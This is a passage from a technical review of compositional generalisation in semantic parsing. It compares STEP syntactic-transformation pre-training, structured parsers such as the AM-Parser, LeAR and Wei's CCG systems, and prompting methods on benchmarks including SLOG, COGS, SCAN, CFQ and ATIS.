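In the fourth row, CONCAT produces "a cat". BRACKET then turns "Mary" and "saw" into `saw ( nsubj Mary )`, because "saw" is the head. Finally, REV puts the object in front of that result.

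Each operation applies to the full output of the operations below it, however long that output is. If Mary had seen "a cat on the mat", REV would move the whole phrase. This training is meant to teach a model to treat phrases as units wherever they occur, as a test such as "The cake on the table burned" requires.

Most of the other operations are variants of these three. One drops the dependent, and another inserts a summary of the relation, such as `( see obj cat )`. Even this short sentence allows 14 × 14 × 14 = 2,744 assignments.

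Lindemann chose dependency trees partly because they use only about 70 types of relation. A corpus of 300,000 sentences yielded more than 10,000 rules for phrase-structure trees. Most of these rules were rare, so a model would have had few training examples of each.

### Training without the tree

The model's input is the sentence and a description of the transformation, with one vector for each pair of relation and operation. The input doesn't include the syntax tree, so the model has to infer that Mary is the subject to write `( nsubj Mary )` in the right place. This also means that nobody needs to run a parser when fine-tuning or using the model later.

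The practice data came from C4, the web text used in T5's original pre-training. An automatic parser analysed 2.1 million sentences, and a program applied two random transformations to each, giving about 4.2 million examples. Training started from T5-base, which has 222 million parameters, and alternated between the transformations and T5's original task of filling in missing words, to preserve what the model had learned about English. For fine-tuning, tunable vectors replaced the description, as in SIP.

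Two control models started from the same T5 and practised on the same parsed sentences:

- **Parsing only.** This model learned to write out the dependency tree, for example `( saw nsubj Mary obj ( cat det a ) )`.
- **One operation.** This model applied a single operation to all relations at once, as in the last two rows of the table above. It practised only 13 transformations, because dropping every dependent would have left a single word.

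### Results with a hundred examples

The researchers then fine-tuned each model on 100 examples of a real task. They used four tasks:

- **Passivisation:** "John hit a ball" becomes "A ball was hit by John".
- **Adjective emphasis:** "The French analysis goes further" becomes "The analysis that goes further is French".
- **Verb emphasis:** "corporate profits may also dip initially" becomes "the dipping of corporate profits may also happen initially".
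- **Chunking:** the model divides a sentence into short labelled phrases, as in "(NP The chairman) (VP promised)", where NP marks a noun phrase and VP a verb phrase.

These tasks measure how quickly a model learns a transformation. They do not hold out any structure, and T5's pretraining data certainly contained many passives. The table gives exact-match accuracy in per cent, averaged over ten random sets of training examples for the first three tasks and five for chunking.

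| Task | T5 | Parsing only | One operation | STEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passivisation | 40.2 | 45.0 | 46.8 | 57.9 |
| Adjective emphasis | 7.3 | 7.7 | 9.8 | 10.9 |
| Verb emphasis | 3.5 | 3.3 | 3.6 | 3.4 |
| Chunking | 34.4 | 39.9 | 45.3 | 53.8 |

The improvements on passivisation and chunking are many times larger than the variation of about two points between training sets. Chunking labels, such as NP, do not exist in dependency trees, so the model had to learn them from the 100 examples.

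STEP beat the parsing-only control by 12.9 points on passivisation and 13.9 on chunking, so extra practice with the same sentences and trees cannot account for most of its advantage. The one-operation control achieved about a third of STEP's improvement over T5 on passivisation and over half on chunking. A narrow set of transformations is therefore useful, but STEP's full method adds a good deal more.

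The source of STEP's lead is less clear, because STEP differs from the one-operation model in several ways. Its transformations are more varied, it receives an explicit description of each one, and it appears to be the only one of the four models with tunable vectors. In SIP, removing such vectors lowered scores by about ten points on both tests with new transducers. A version of STEP without the vectors would show how much of its lead comes from the variety of the practice tasks.

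Some of the training was also fairly direct practice for passives. One of the 14 operations puts the dependent first and inserts "by", as in `a cat ( obj by Mary saw )`. Training on this operation may explain part of the improvement over T5, but not the lead over the one-operation model, which was also trained on it.

STEP did not help with verb emphasis. Exact-match scores were too low to be informative, but the number of edits needed to correct the output, relative to the length of the reference, fell only from 46.7% to 45.6%, compared with 18.3% to 8.4% for passivisation. The STEP paper suggests that the model had trouble reusing its practised transformations here, and experiments on the model's attention heads support this. The task also requires turning a verb into a noun and adding a new main verb, which none of the 14 operations does.

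### Effects on held-out structures

The SLOG benchmark tests the harder claim that STEP helps with structures missing from the fine-tuning data. The experiment used the variable-free format, so its scores are not comparable with the 90.7% that Wei reports for a parser on formulas with variables. The table gives average percentage accuracy over ten runs.

| Category | Types | T5 | Parsing only | One operation | STEP |
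|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modifiers in new positions | 4 | 79.5 | 82.8 | 88.6 | 87.5 |
| New recursion depths | 6 | 71.1 | 72.2 | 79.0 | 79.8 |
| New kinds of question | 5 | 82.4 | 78.8 | 84.2 | 84.8 |
| New gap positions | 2 | 81.4 | 86.8 | 44.8 | 47.6 |
| Overall | 17 | 77.6 | 78.3 | 78.8 | 79.3 |

T5 and STEP differ by 1.7 points overall, which is less than the standard deviation of STEP's own runs (2.3 points), so the overall difference alone is poor evidence that the method helps. But that average includes two gap types on which STEP does worse than T5. Without them, STEP averages 83.5% and T5 77.1%.

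The one-operation model did about as well as STEP in every category. The variety of transformations, which may have mattered for passives and chunking, therefore made little difference on SLOG. Results for individual types show more precisely what helped:

| Type | T5 | Parsing only | One operation | STEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase on a subject | 74.5 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 |
| Relative clause on a subject | 70.4 | 69.1 | 88.4 | 89.4 |
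| Relative clause on an indirect object | 73.0 | 67.1 | 70.7 | 65.7 |
| Nested "that" clauses, depths 5–12 | 42.5 | 50.9 | 73.0 | 74.5 |
| Nested prepositional phrases, depths 5–12 | 75.0 | 70.8 | 78.5 | 87.3 |
| Centre embedding, depths 5–12 | 8.9 | 11.5 | 22.7 | 17.3 |
| Gap at the indirect object of a relative clause | 62.9 | 73.8 | 11.7 | 16.5 |
| Gap at the indirect object of a question | 100.0 | 99.8 | 77.8 | 78.8 |

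All three kinds of extra training led to the same score on sentences such as "The cake on the table burned". Training models to write out dependency trees was enough to reach that score, so this result is not evidence for the benefit of transformations in particular. Subjects with a relative clause provide better evidence, because only the models trained on transformations improved on them.

Results on nested "that" clauses also suggest that practising transformations helps, since STEP improved on T5 by 32 points and the parsing-only model by only 8. Familiarity with nested brackets cannot explain most of STEP's gain, because the parsing-only model had also written many of them. Practice with long outputs cannot explain it either, because only STEP's practice outputs were limited in length.

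Lindemann also checked whether the practice sentences contained deep recursion. Only ten had chains of five or more embedded clauses, according to a count of the relation `xcomp`. This count may be too low, because `xcomp` normally marks clauses without their own subject, as in "Emma wants to leave", while "that" clauses have a different label. The evidence is clearer for centre embedding. Lindemann found no practice sentence with a depth of two or more, yet accuracy at depths 5 to 12 roughly doubled. STEP still got more than four fifths of those sentences wrong.

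### Why gaps became harder

The fall from 81.4% to 47.6% on new gap positions is the largest change in any category, and the STEP paper does not explain it. The parsing-only model had the best score, so dependency trees as such are not the cause. Practising transformations may teach a model to process each phrase in the position where it appears, whereas a gap requires the model to interpret a phrase in a different position.

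Differences in fine-tuning are another possible explanation. The researchers chose the settings for each model separately, so the models received very different amounts of training. The number of updates in the table follows from the batch size, the number of passes through the data and the 32,755 training examples.

| Model | Passes through the data | Updates | New gap positions |
|---|---|---|---|
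| Parsing only | 50 | about 68,000 | 86.8% |
| T5 | 50 | about 17,000 | 81.4% |
| STEP | 15 | about 10,000 | 47.6% |
| One operation | 22 | about 10,000 | 44.8% |

The models with more training did better on gaps. Csordás and colleagues also found that longer training greatly raised accuracy on COGS, so stopping earlier could explain some or all of the drop. The four models differ in other ways too, so comparing them cannot settle this. A simple test would be to fine-tune STEP and T5 for the same number of updates.

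### Longer questions about flights

ATIS, a collection of questions about flights, tests models on more natural language. In its length split, the training formulas have at most three conditions, such as a departure city or an airline, and the test formulas have four or more. The table gives average percentage accuracy over five runs, with standard deviations for the length split.

| Model | Random split | Length split |
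|---|---|---|
| T5 | 85.5 | 32.0 ± 4.4 |
| Parsing only | 84.9 | 27.5 ± 2.0 |
| One operation | 82.9 | 30.4 ± 1.5 |
| STEP | 84.2 | 38.4 ± 2.7 |

STEP improved on T5 by 6.4 points on longer formulas but did slightly worse on familiar ones. Neither control improved on T5, so the full method seems to matter here, unlike on SLOG. Tag and Permute, a parser designed for such tasks, averaged 41.4% on the longer formulas, but its runs varied so much that its lead over STEP is uncertain.

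Together with the SLOG results, this supports a bias towards treating phrases as units that a model can move and nest, at least for formulas without variables. Lindemann leaves formulas with variables and languages other than English to future work. Because of the cost of pre-training, the researchers also did not compare different sets of operations or check which of the 14 were useful.

Lindemann doubts that STEP fully carries out the tree operations internally, since this would be hard for a network with a fixed number of layers when the trees are very deep. SIP's hidden states track the states of a transducer, but nobody has shown an equally complete simulation for trees. STEP may therefore help without teaching the model the general recursive procedure.

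### Larger models and other kinds of practice

The researchers tested STEP only on T5-base. They see no reason it should work less well for large decoder-only models, though Lindemann adds that such models probably need it less.

One later experiment suggests that large models still have trouble combining transformations. In *On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information*, Chen, Miller and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3, an eight-billion-parameter decoder-only model, on ten syntactic transformations and several pairs of them. For example, the model might turn a sentence into a passive and then into a question, as in "Was the makeup applied for the photoshoot by the artist?" There were 1,400 to 2,000 examples of each single transformation and nearly 500 of each pair.

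The model got 96.4% of the single transformations right. When Chen and colleagues also gave it the result of the first step, it got 82.7% right for pairs of transformations it had trained on, but only 4.9% for new pairs. A version trained without intermediate results got 74.4% right for trained pairs and 8.5% for new ones. With the first step already done, only one familiar transformation remained, so the model probably struggled mainly with the new combination of labels in the instruction.

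The test had only two new pairs, so its results are rough at best. It also didn't test STEP, whose practice examples constantly combine operations in new ways. But it shows that a large model can learn individual transformations almost perfectly without learning to combine them.

In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) moved the artificial practice to the start of training, training language models on formal languages before any ordinary text. A one-billion-parameter model prepared this way predicted text as well as one without the preparation, using 33% less training data, and generalised better on linguistic tests. Hu and colleagues attribute the benefit to a bias that carries over from the formal languages to natural language.

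Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, repeated the approach with models of up to seven billion parameters and much more text. Artificial practice still reduced the amount of ordinary training needed, by at least 21 billion tokens at three billion parameters. But models that did better on general tasks were not consistently better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Only the kinds of practice that improved long-range retrieval helped on general tasks. The researchers measured this retrieval by having models repeat a list of nouns from earlier in the text.

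This also raises a question about STEP, whose transformations give a model practice in finding and copying pieces of its input. Neither control separates that skill from syntax. A third control could apply the same operations to trees whose words are connected at random. If this control matched STEP on passives and chunking, the improvement would come from general practice in rearranging text, and the case for a syntactic bias would be much weaker.

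## Parsers with linguistic structure built in

STEP tries to teach a model about phrases through training. Other researchers build linguistic structure into the model itself, as trees, word types or fixed rules for combining meanings. If one of these models passes a test that T5 fails, the built-in structure may be what T5 lacks, although most of these models differ from T5 in several other ways.

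### How the AM-Parser builds a formula

The AM-Parser is older than COGS, and its designers meant it for turning ordinary text into graphs of meaning. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* adapts it to COGS by rewriting each formula as a graph, where nodes stand for things and events and labelled edges stand for roles. For "A cake on a table burned", the parser works in three steps:

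1. A network gives each word a supertag, a small piece of graph with empty slots for whatever the word needs. "Burned" has a slot for the thing that burned, and "on" has a slot for the noun after it. "A" gets an empty tag.
2. Another network scores possible links between the words, and the parser chooses the best dependency tree. Here "burned" governs "cake", "cake" governs "on", and "on" governs "table".
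3. A program combines the pieces with two fixed operations. Apply puts one piece into a slot of another, as with the table and "on", or the cake and "burned". Modify attaches a piece to a node, as with "on a table" and the cake.

Only the first two steps involve learning. The third works the same way at any depth and runs as many operations as the sentence needs, so the complexity argument against Transformers, which rests on their fixed number of steps, does not apply to it. This helps explain the parser's near-perfect scores on every kind of recursion in SLOG.

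With the operations alone, the first version for COGS got 100% of the nested clauses right but only 41% of the nested prepositional phrases. A verb such as "said" has one slot for a clause, which leaves little ambiguity, but a noun can take any number of modifiers, and the parser could not reliably determine which noun each phrase belonged to. Giving the second network the distance between words raised accuracy on nested prepositional phrases to 99% and on modified subjects from 49% to 78%.

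These scores come from a version of the parser that uses the pre-trained encoder BERT and the larger COGS training set, which has 100 sentences per tested word. Without BERT and with the standard training set, the parser still averaged 74.6% on the three structural types. Pre-training therefore does not explain most of its advantage over seq2seq models.

### Why it fails on gaps

The AM-Parser scored zero on questions such as "What did Liam say that the bear painted?" because Li and colleagues used a version that builds only projective trees, in which each word and everything below it form an unbroken stretch of the sentence. In this question, "what" belongs under "painted", but "say" stands between them and is not under "painted", so the correct tree is not projective. A version that allows non-projective trees got 36% of these questions right but did worse on most other types. The zero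 therefore comes from the tree-building method, not the two operations. Li and colleagues expect LeAR to have the same difficulty, because its phrase trees are equivalent to projective ones.

Rare supertags cause the other failures. For "What did Emma sell to Liam?", the parser made "what" the seller and Emma the thing sold. The right supertag for "sell" occurred in training, but much less often than the wrong one. Accuracy on questions about direct and indirect objects ranged from 0% to 80% depending on the random starting point. Rare supertags also explain the score of zero on relative clauses such as "the cat that Emma gave a cake to".

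This is a familiar weakness of taggers that choose from a fixed list of categories. According to *Geometry-Aware Supertagging with Heterogeneous Dynamic Convolutions* (2022), such taggers can hardly learn very rare categories and do not predict those absent from training. The tagger in *Supertagging the Long Tail with Tree-Structured Decoding of Complex Categories* (Prange, Schneider and Srikumar, 2020) instead built categories from smaller parts and could produce some that were absent from training. A similar tagger might help the AM-Parser with gaps.

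### LeAR: trees without examples of trees

Liu, An and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Algebraic Recombination for Compositional Generalization*, built a parser called LeAR around a formal statement of compositionality:

m(f(e₁, …, eₖ)) = g(m(e₁), …, m(eₖ))

Here m gives the meaning of an expression, f joins expressions into a larger one, and g is the matching operation on meanings. So the meaning of a phrase depends only on the meanings of its parts and how they are joined.

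One part of LeAR repeatedly joins two neighbouring pieces of the sentence until a single tree covers the whole sentence, and another assigns meanings to words and operations to phrases. LeAR is trained without the correct trees. It tries out trees and operations, and receives a reward based on how much the resulting formula overlaps with the correct one.

Two features of LeAR discourage it from learning that only objects take modifiers. Once it has recognised a phrase, it replaces the details with one of a few symbols, so "the cake on the plate" can get the same symbol as "the cake". It also chooses the operation for each phrase using only that phrase. LeAR scored 97.7% on COGS, and 93% on modified subjects in a later replication.

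LeAR also averaged 90.9% on the MCD splits of CFQ, compared with about 41% for the 11-billion-parameter T5. Removing the symbols lowered this to 85.4%, and letting the operations depend on context lowered it to 87.9%. Accuracy fell more, to 71.9%, when Liu and colleagues did not train LeAR on short sentences first, and scores then varied greatly between runs. LeAR's success therefore depends partly on how it is trained, as well as on its linguistic design.

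### Supertags with matching arguments

Petit, Corro and Yvon (2023), in *Structural generalization in COGS*, offer the best-controlled comparison, because they tested the same kind of network with and without built-in linguistic structure. Their supertags list the arguments a word needs and the roles it fills. For example, "ate" needs an agent and a theme, while "cat" might fill the agent role. The parser accepts a set of supertags only if each role is needed exactly as many times as it is filled. It then pairs each word that needs an argument with a word that fills that role.

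This requirement can correct a biased tagger. In "A donkey in the room sold Ella a donut", the network labelled the donkey as a theme, probably because modified nouns in training are always objects. That left two themes and no agent. Because "sold" needs one of each, the parser made the donkey the agent instead.

Without supertags, the parser scored 11.6% on modified subjects and zero on both kinds of nesting. With supertags and no pre-training, it scored 75.0% on modified subjects and 100% on both kinds of nesting. Requiring the number of roles to match was essential for modified subjects. The tagger labelled every word correctly in 75% of these sentences with this requirement, but in only 9% when it chose each tag separately. For nested sentences, the tags it chose separately were already almost always right.

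Training also affected generalisation. Petit and colleagues froze each part of the network as soon as it was perfect on familiar sentences, which raised accuracy on modified subjects from 51.1% to 75.0%. Csordás and colleagues found that Transformers, by contrast, did better on COGS when training continued.

### Tag and Permute: structure without trees

*Compositional Generalization without Trees using Multiset Tagging and Latent Permutations* (Lindemann, Koller and Titov, 2023) tests whether a parser needs trees. Its model, also known as Tag and Permute, first predicts an unordered collection of output tokens for each word. For "slept", this might be `sleep`, `agent` and a variable. The model then orders the tokens by choosing which one follows which, using each exactly once. The bias is that a word should contribute the same tokens wherever it appears, and that choosing tokens is a separate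 problem from ordering them.

The table compares the systems' accuracy on COGS in per cent. The AM-Parser and Tag and Permute use pre-trained encoders, and the AM-Parser also has the larger training set. The Tag and Permute scores ignore the order of terms.

| System | What is built in | Modified subjects | Nested prepositional phrases | Nested clauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petit and colleagues, without supertags | a graph whose links are chosen separately | 12 | 0 | 0 |
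| Petit and colleagues, with supertags | matching numbers of roles | 75 | 100 | 100 |
| Tag and Permute | tokens for each word, then an order | 33 | 91 | 82 |
| AM-Parser with distances | supertags, a tree and two operations | 78 | 99 | 100 |
| LeAR | a tree and a list of operations | 93 | 99 | 100 |

A model can evidently handle deep nesting without building an explicit tree. Lindemann and colleagues acknowledge that their encoder, RoBERTa, may represent trees implicitly, but Petit and colleagues got perfect scores on nesting without a pre-trained encoder or a syntax tree. All four systems that could handle nesting did worse on modified subjects. Tag and Permute chose the right tokens in only half of the sentences with modified subjects, so token order was not its only problem.

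Tag and Permute's bias also helps with natural requests. On long commands for calendars, documents and email, the parser scored 58 to 74%, while BART scored 1 to 37%. On ATIS, a dataset of flight questions, the parser beat BART by 22 points on longer formulas but trailed it by 10 on the random split.

### Putting the grammar into the training data

A grammar can also supply structure before training, without changing the seq2seq model. Qiu, Shaw and colleagues (2022) did this in *Improving compositional generalization with latent structure and data augmentation*. According to Lindemann and colleagues, they inferred a grammar from the training data that generates sentences together with their formulas, then used it to produce extra training examples. The resulting model scored 99% on COGS.

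In this method, the generalisation comes from the grammar. The grammar can nest phrases without limit, but Yao and Koller found that the network handled nesting only as deep as in the added examples. The method is better suited to gaps in the data such as modified subjects, which a single batch of new sentences can fill.

### Categories with a direction

Wei's two 2026 systems use categories from Combinatory Categorial Grammar (CCG). *Dynamic ordering in sequence generation in Transformers* (2026) explains that these categories combine basic types, such as S for a sentence and NP for a noun phrase, with slashes that show direction. A word of type `S\NP` needs a noun phrase on its left to make a sentence, while `S/NP` needs one on its right. A transitive verb is `(S\NP)/NP` because it takes its object on the right and then its subject on the left.

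Wei gives the example "The dog chased the cat beside a car". After removing the articles, the parser joins neighbouring pieces as follows:

| Left piece | Right piece | Result | Added to the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| beside | car | `NP\NP` | nothing |
| cat | beside car | `NP` | the car modifies the cat |
| chased | cat beside car | `S\NP` | the cat is the theme |
| dog | chased cat beside car | `S` | the dog is the agent |

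Wei's first system, from April 2026, learns to imitate this process with a cellular automaton, a row of cells that repeatedly update based on their own state and the states of their two neighbours. BERT supplies the starting states, which are reduced to one of 32 codes per word. The automaton scored 67.3% overall on SLOG, with little variation between runs. It scored 100% on every kind of recursion but zero on subjects with a prepositional phrase, in COGS as well as SLOG.

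The phrase "without Hand-Written Rules" in the title applies only to the automaton's own updates. Wei designed the 24 categories, and the automaton learned to reproduce the output of a parser that joins them using hand-written rules. Similar rules turn the automaton's answers into formulas.

Wei's explanation of the automaton's failures is also incomplete. The automaton was right on 47 of the 1,000 sentences with a relative clause on the subject, including "The girl that the duck broke hoped that a cake was burned". Wei says the relative clause in that sentence belongs to the embedded clause, but it modifies "the girl", the subject of the main verb "hoped". The automaton therefore did not always fail when a modifier came before the main verb.

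The July system drops the automaton and applies the joining rules directly. A small network on top of BERT chooses among 26 categories, and 37 rules complete the parse. The parser scored 75.9% on SLOG, compared with 70.8% for the AM-Parser. With DeBERTa-v3-large, a bigger and newer encoder, it scored 90.7%.

### Does direction explain the gains?

Wei attributes the advantage over the AM-Parser to direction, which the AM-Parser's operations ignore, and argues that direction helps in exactly the cases where position matters. With BERT, Wei's parser scored higher than the AM-Parser on all five types that put a modifier or gap in a new position, by an average of 29.9 points, but lower on all six types of recursion, by an average of 31.9 points.

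That pattern is weaker than it looks. One type, relative clauses with a gap at the indirect object, accounts for nearly two thirds of the average gain. The AM-Parser scored zero on this type, which Li and colleagues trace to rare supertags. Without it, the average lead is 13 points, and the lead is larger than the variation between runs only for subjects with a prepositional phrase (92.8% against 57.6%). The losses on recursion do not support the argument either, because the two parsers should do equally well on recursion if direction is irrelevant to depth.

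The automaton is stronger evidence against this explanation. It also used BERT and directed categories, yet it scored zero on subjects with a prepositional phrase, while the AM-Parser scored 57.6% without direction. In the April paper, Wei credited the AM-Parser's success on subjects to its lack of direction. The main change between April and July was that a program now applied the joining rules, which treat a modified noun phrase as an ordinary noun phrase on either side of the verb.

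Wei explains that you cannot remove direction from the parser to test its effect, because every rule depends on it, and invites others to find an undirected system that does as well. Petit and colleagues' supertags have no direction, and their parser got 75% of the modified subjects in COGS right without pre-training. This is lower than Wei's 92.8% on a different benchmark, but it suggests that most of this ability does not depend on direction.

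The 90.7% is even weaker evidence about direction, because Wei did not test the AM-Parser with the stronger encoder, DeBERTa-v3-large. With the other eight encoders in the study, Wei's parser scored between 69.8% and 79.9%, and with two of them it scored slightly below the AM-Parser.

Scoring may also differ. Wei compares only the links between words, and treats questions like "Who slept?" as having no links to compare. The score therefore seems to ignore the term that connects a verb to "who" or "what". SLOG's score includes that term, and leaving it out was T5's most common error on questions with a gap in an embedded clause. If Wei's score ignores it, Wei's results on questions are not comparable with those of other models.

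The July paper also repeats the April paper's mistaken claim that SLOG's training set has no relative clauses or questions. The July parser's results rule this out, because its tagger assigns separate categories to question words and to the "that" of a relative clause, which it could not have learned to do without examples. The parser was therefore combining familiar constructions in new ways, which is impressive but easier than handling constructions absent from its training data.

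### What the designer supplies and what the network learns

One objection to all these systems is that their scores measure what the designers put in. It applies most strongly to Wei's July parser, in which six of the 26 categories and 19 of the 37 rules exist mainly for the constructions that SLOG adds. One category is for relative clauses whose gap is the recipient, a type that SLOG holds out. Since a grammar generated all the sentences, a parser with closely matching rules already contains much of the answer.

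The AM-Parser is less open to this objection because its two operations come from work on other data and it performs well on ordinary text. But its distance feature suits a convention of COGS, in which a prepositional phrase always modifies the nearest noun to its left.

However, built-in rules do not guarantee success, because the network still has to choose the right word types in unfamiliar sentences. With identical rules and BERT, Wei's July parser scored from 0% to 99.6% on nested "that" clauses across runs. The rules exclude many wrong answers and make it possible for the parser to produce the right one. Comparisons like that of Petit and colleagues, which add one piece of structure and keep the rest of the system much the same, are therefore better evidence of which bias helps than a high score is.

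A practical drawback of these parsers is that they can need redesigning for a new type of formula. LeAR needs a list of operations for each type, and Petit and colleagues point out that writing one takes experts in the domain. The AM-Parser could not produce SLOG's variable-free formulas, whereas T5 only needed fine-tuning on them. *Strengthening Structural Inductive Biases by Pre-training to Perform Syntactic Transformations* describes the AM-Parser and Tag and Permute as specialised systems, and its method, STEP, aims for a similar bias without a new architecture.

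Soulos, Conklin and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Generalization Across Distributional Shifts with Sparse Tree Operations*, argue that systems with a symbolic core are brittle and hard to scale. Their alternative represents trees as vectors and has three general operations: take the left branch, take the right branch, or join two trees. A Transformer learns which operations to use and can blend them, so no one has to write rules for each task. Their system lacks some of the guarantees of a fixed program, and they report that the Transformer still has its usual difficulty generalising on some tasks.

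## Meta-learning, prompting and reinforcement learning on the same tests

Structured parsers do well on these tests because their designers supply part of the grammar. Other researchers keep the network's design and change its size, its prompt or how it learns. Some of these methods score above 99% on SCAN or COGS, but often because the experimenter supplies structure in another way.

### Pre-training and larger models

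In *Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing*, Furrer, van Zee and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned T5 models with 60 million to 11 billion parameters on SCAN and CFQ. They also trained the smallest model from random weights. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model | SCAN "jump" | SCAN "around right" | SCAN length | CFQ, MCD splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-small, no pre-training | 1.4 | 5.3 | 19.4 | 21.4 |
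| T5-small | 84.1 | 31.8 | 10.9 | 28.0 |
| T5-base | 99.5 | 33.2 | 14.4 | 31.2 |
| T5-large | 98.3 | 46.8 | 5.2 | 34.8 |
| T5-3B | 99.0 | 27.4 | 3.3 | 40.2 |
| T5-11B | 98.3 | 49.2 | 2.0 | 40.9 |

Pre-training nearly solved the "jump" split. Furrer and colleagues suggest that pre-training gives similar words similar vectors, which helps a model use "jump" where it has seen "walk". This explanation fits Patel and colleagues' finding that the vector for "jump" moved closer to those of other verbs as networks improved on this split.

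Pre-training lowered scores on longer outputs. *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (2020) points out that about 80% of the commands in this test set contain a pattern such as "walk around left thrice", which needs 24 actions by itself and so cannot occur in training. A model that failed only on these commands would score about 20%, close to the result without pre-training. The largest model scored 2.0%, so it also failed on most of the commands without such a pattern.

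Specialised designs did not transfer well either. A network almost identical to Russin and colleagues' two-stream model scored 98.8% on "jump" but 7.1% on CFQ, less than half an ordinary Transformer's score.

Qiu, Shaw and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Impact of Model Scale for Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing*, extended the comparison to PaLM, a decoder-only model with up to 540 billion parameters. They compared fine-tuning with two methods that leave the network's weights unchanged. Prompt tuning trains 100 vectors placed in front of the input. In-context learning puts solved examples in the prompt, which in this study a search program picked for their similarity to the test sentence. The COGS formulas were in the variable-free format, which is easier for pre-trained models.

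| Model | Method | COGS, ordinary test | COGS, generalisation set | CFQ, first MCD split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-small | fine-tuning | 100.0 | 88.7 | 55.9 |
| T5-11B | fine-tuning | 100.0 | 89.8 | 55.5 |
| PaLM 62B | fine-tuning | 100.0 | 93.6 | 79.2 |
| T5-11B | prompt tuning | 100.0 | 89.5 | 66.9 |
| PaLM 8B | in-context learning | 44.8 | 32.1 | 1.0 |
| PaLM 540B | in-context learning | 77.1 | 58.8 | 10.5 |

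Making T5 almost 200 times larger barely changed its fine-tuned scores on these two tests. Qiu and colleagues found that larger fine-tuned models were more likely to repeat familiar pieces of output. For the question "what river flows through m0", the largest T5 produced the relation for a river's location instead of the one for flowing through a place. The first relation followed "river" 51 times in the training formulas, and the second followed it four times.

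The fine-tuned models still learned some structure. A model that got every lexical item in COGS right and every structural item wrong would score 85.7%, so PaLM, which scored 93.6%, must have got at least 55% of the structural items right. The remaining errors were mostly on deep recursion.

In-context learning improved with model size, but its low scores are weak evidence about structural generalisation, because the largest model also got 23% of the ordinary test sentences wrong. Much of the difficulty was with notation, since COGS represents "a boy", "the boy" and "James" in three different ways, and confusing them lowered the model's score by 29 percentage points.

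### Solving a SCAN command in steps

A different kind of prompt nearly solved SCAN in the same year. Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, had a model first divide a command into simpler ones and then solve them in order, with each answer added to the prompt for the next. For "jump around left thrice", the first stage produces a list of three commands, and the second translates them:

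1. "jump left" becomes `"TURN_LEFT" + "JUMP"`.
2. "jump around left" becomes `("TURN_LEFT" + "JUMP") * 4`.
3. "jump around left thrice" becomes `("TURN_LEFT" + "JUMP") * 4 * 3`.

An ordinary program then expands the last line into 24 actions. The model sees eight worked examples of dividing commands and fourteen of translating them, and its weights are not updated. The table gives accuracy in per cent on the length split for three versions of GPT-3. In chain-of-thought prompting, the model sees the same fourteen translations with their intermediate steps but does not divide the command first. Standard prompting also leaves out the intermediate steps.

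| Prompt | code-davinci-001 | text-davinci-002 | code-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.4 | 6.0 | 16.7 |
| Chain of thought | 0.0 | 0.0 | 16.2 |
| Least-to-most | 60.7 | 76.0 | 99.7 |

The best model scored the same on every other split and on the whole dataset. It made 13 errors on the length split. It misapplied "twice" or "thrice" after "around" in six of them and treated "after" as "and" in the other seven.

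This test differs from the original, in which networks had to work out the rules from training data with a gap. Zhou and colleagues chose the fourteen translations to "fully cover the semantics" of SCAN, so the model has no rules left to discover. One of the eight examples of dividing commands is "look around right thrice and walk", which contains the pattern missing from the length split's training data. With the compact notation, the model also doesn't have to write long outputs.

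The experiment measures whether a model can apply known rules in a new combination. This is still difficult, since the best model got only 16.2% right with the same translations and notation when the command was not divided into steps. Dividing the command therefore accounted for most of the improvement, and people had written the examples showing how to do it.

Least-to-most prompting doesn't entirely remove the effect of length. In another task, the model saw examples with two and three words, then had to join the last letters of the words in longer lists. With least-to-most prompting, it got 94.0% of four-word lists and 74.0% of twelve-word lists right, compared with 84.2% and 31.8% with chain-of-thought prompting.

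### Extending the method to questions and sentences

English is harder to divide up than SCAN. A phrase can also need a different translation in a different sentence. In CFQ, "a art director" (the dataset's own grammar) sometimes stands for a person's profession and sometimes for that person's relation to a film. Drozdov, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models*, therefore turned least-to-most prompting into a longer procedure:

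1. A series of prompts has the model find the clauses, noun phrases and verb phrases in the sentence, which gives a tree.
2. A program uses the tree to pick solved examples that share as many parts as possible with the sentence.
3. The model translates a series of increasingly complex sentences, ending with the original. Each one is a complete sentence, so its parts have some context.

With code-davinci-002, this method averaged 95.0% on the three MCD splits of CFQ, compared with 90.9% for LeAR, the best earlier system. The method used 1,000 training questions per split, about 1% of the data, and put between 4 and 35 of them in each prompt. On COGS it scored 99.2%. Even if every error had been on a structural item, the model would have got about 94% of the structural items right, far more than ordinary fine-tuned models do.

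The experimenters supplied much of the structure. They decided which phrases the model should look for and wrote the prompts for finding them. For nested "that" clauses in COGS, one prompt extracts the outermost clause, and a program repeats the prompt until no clauses are left. The method He used for logical formulas also handled the repetition outside the network. Drozdov and colleagues chose 89 COGS examples by hand to cover different kinds of verb, and added 28 fixed examples. They used the variable-free format and, before scoring, added any missing closing brackets, a correction that matters most for deeply nested formulas.

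Dividing the sentence also explains only part of the CFQ result. On 500 questions from the first MCD split, the full method scored 94.4%, chain of thought 87.2% and plain examples 80.8%. In the earlier comparison, a PaLM model with almost nine times as many parameters as the largest fine-tuned PaLM scored only 10.5% on that split from plain examples. The two experiments used different models and different ways of choosing examples. Drozdov and colleagues also took a majority vote over sixteen answers and replaced database codes with readable names. The readable names alone probably do not make the task much easier, because T5-base scored about the same with them as without.

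CFQ and COGS had been public for about two years by then, so the model might have seen the test items before. Drozdov and colleagues consider memorisation unlikely because plain examples worked less well and because the model had to translate intermediate sentences that were not in the dataset. The first reason is weaker than the second, since the model already scored a high 80.8% with plain examples. Neither reason rules out that the model had learned the general form of the answers from public copies of the data. Kim and colleagues used invented words to show how much earlier exposure of this kind can raise a score.

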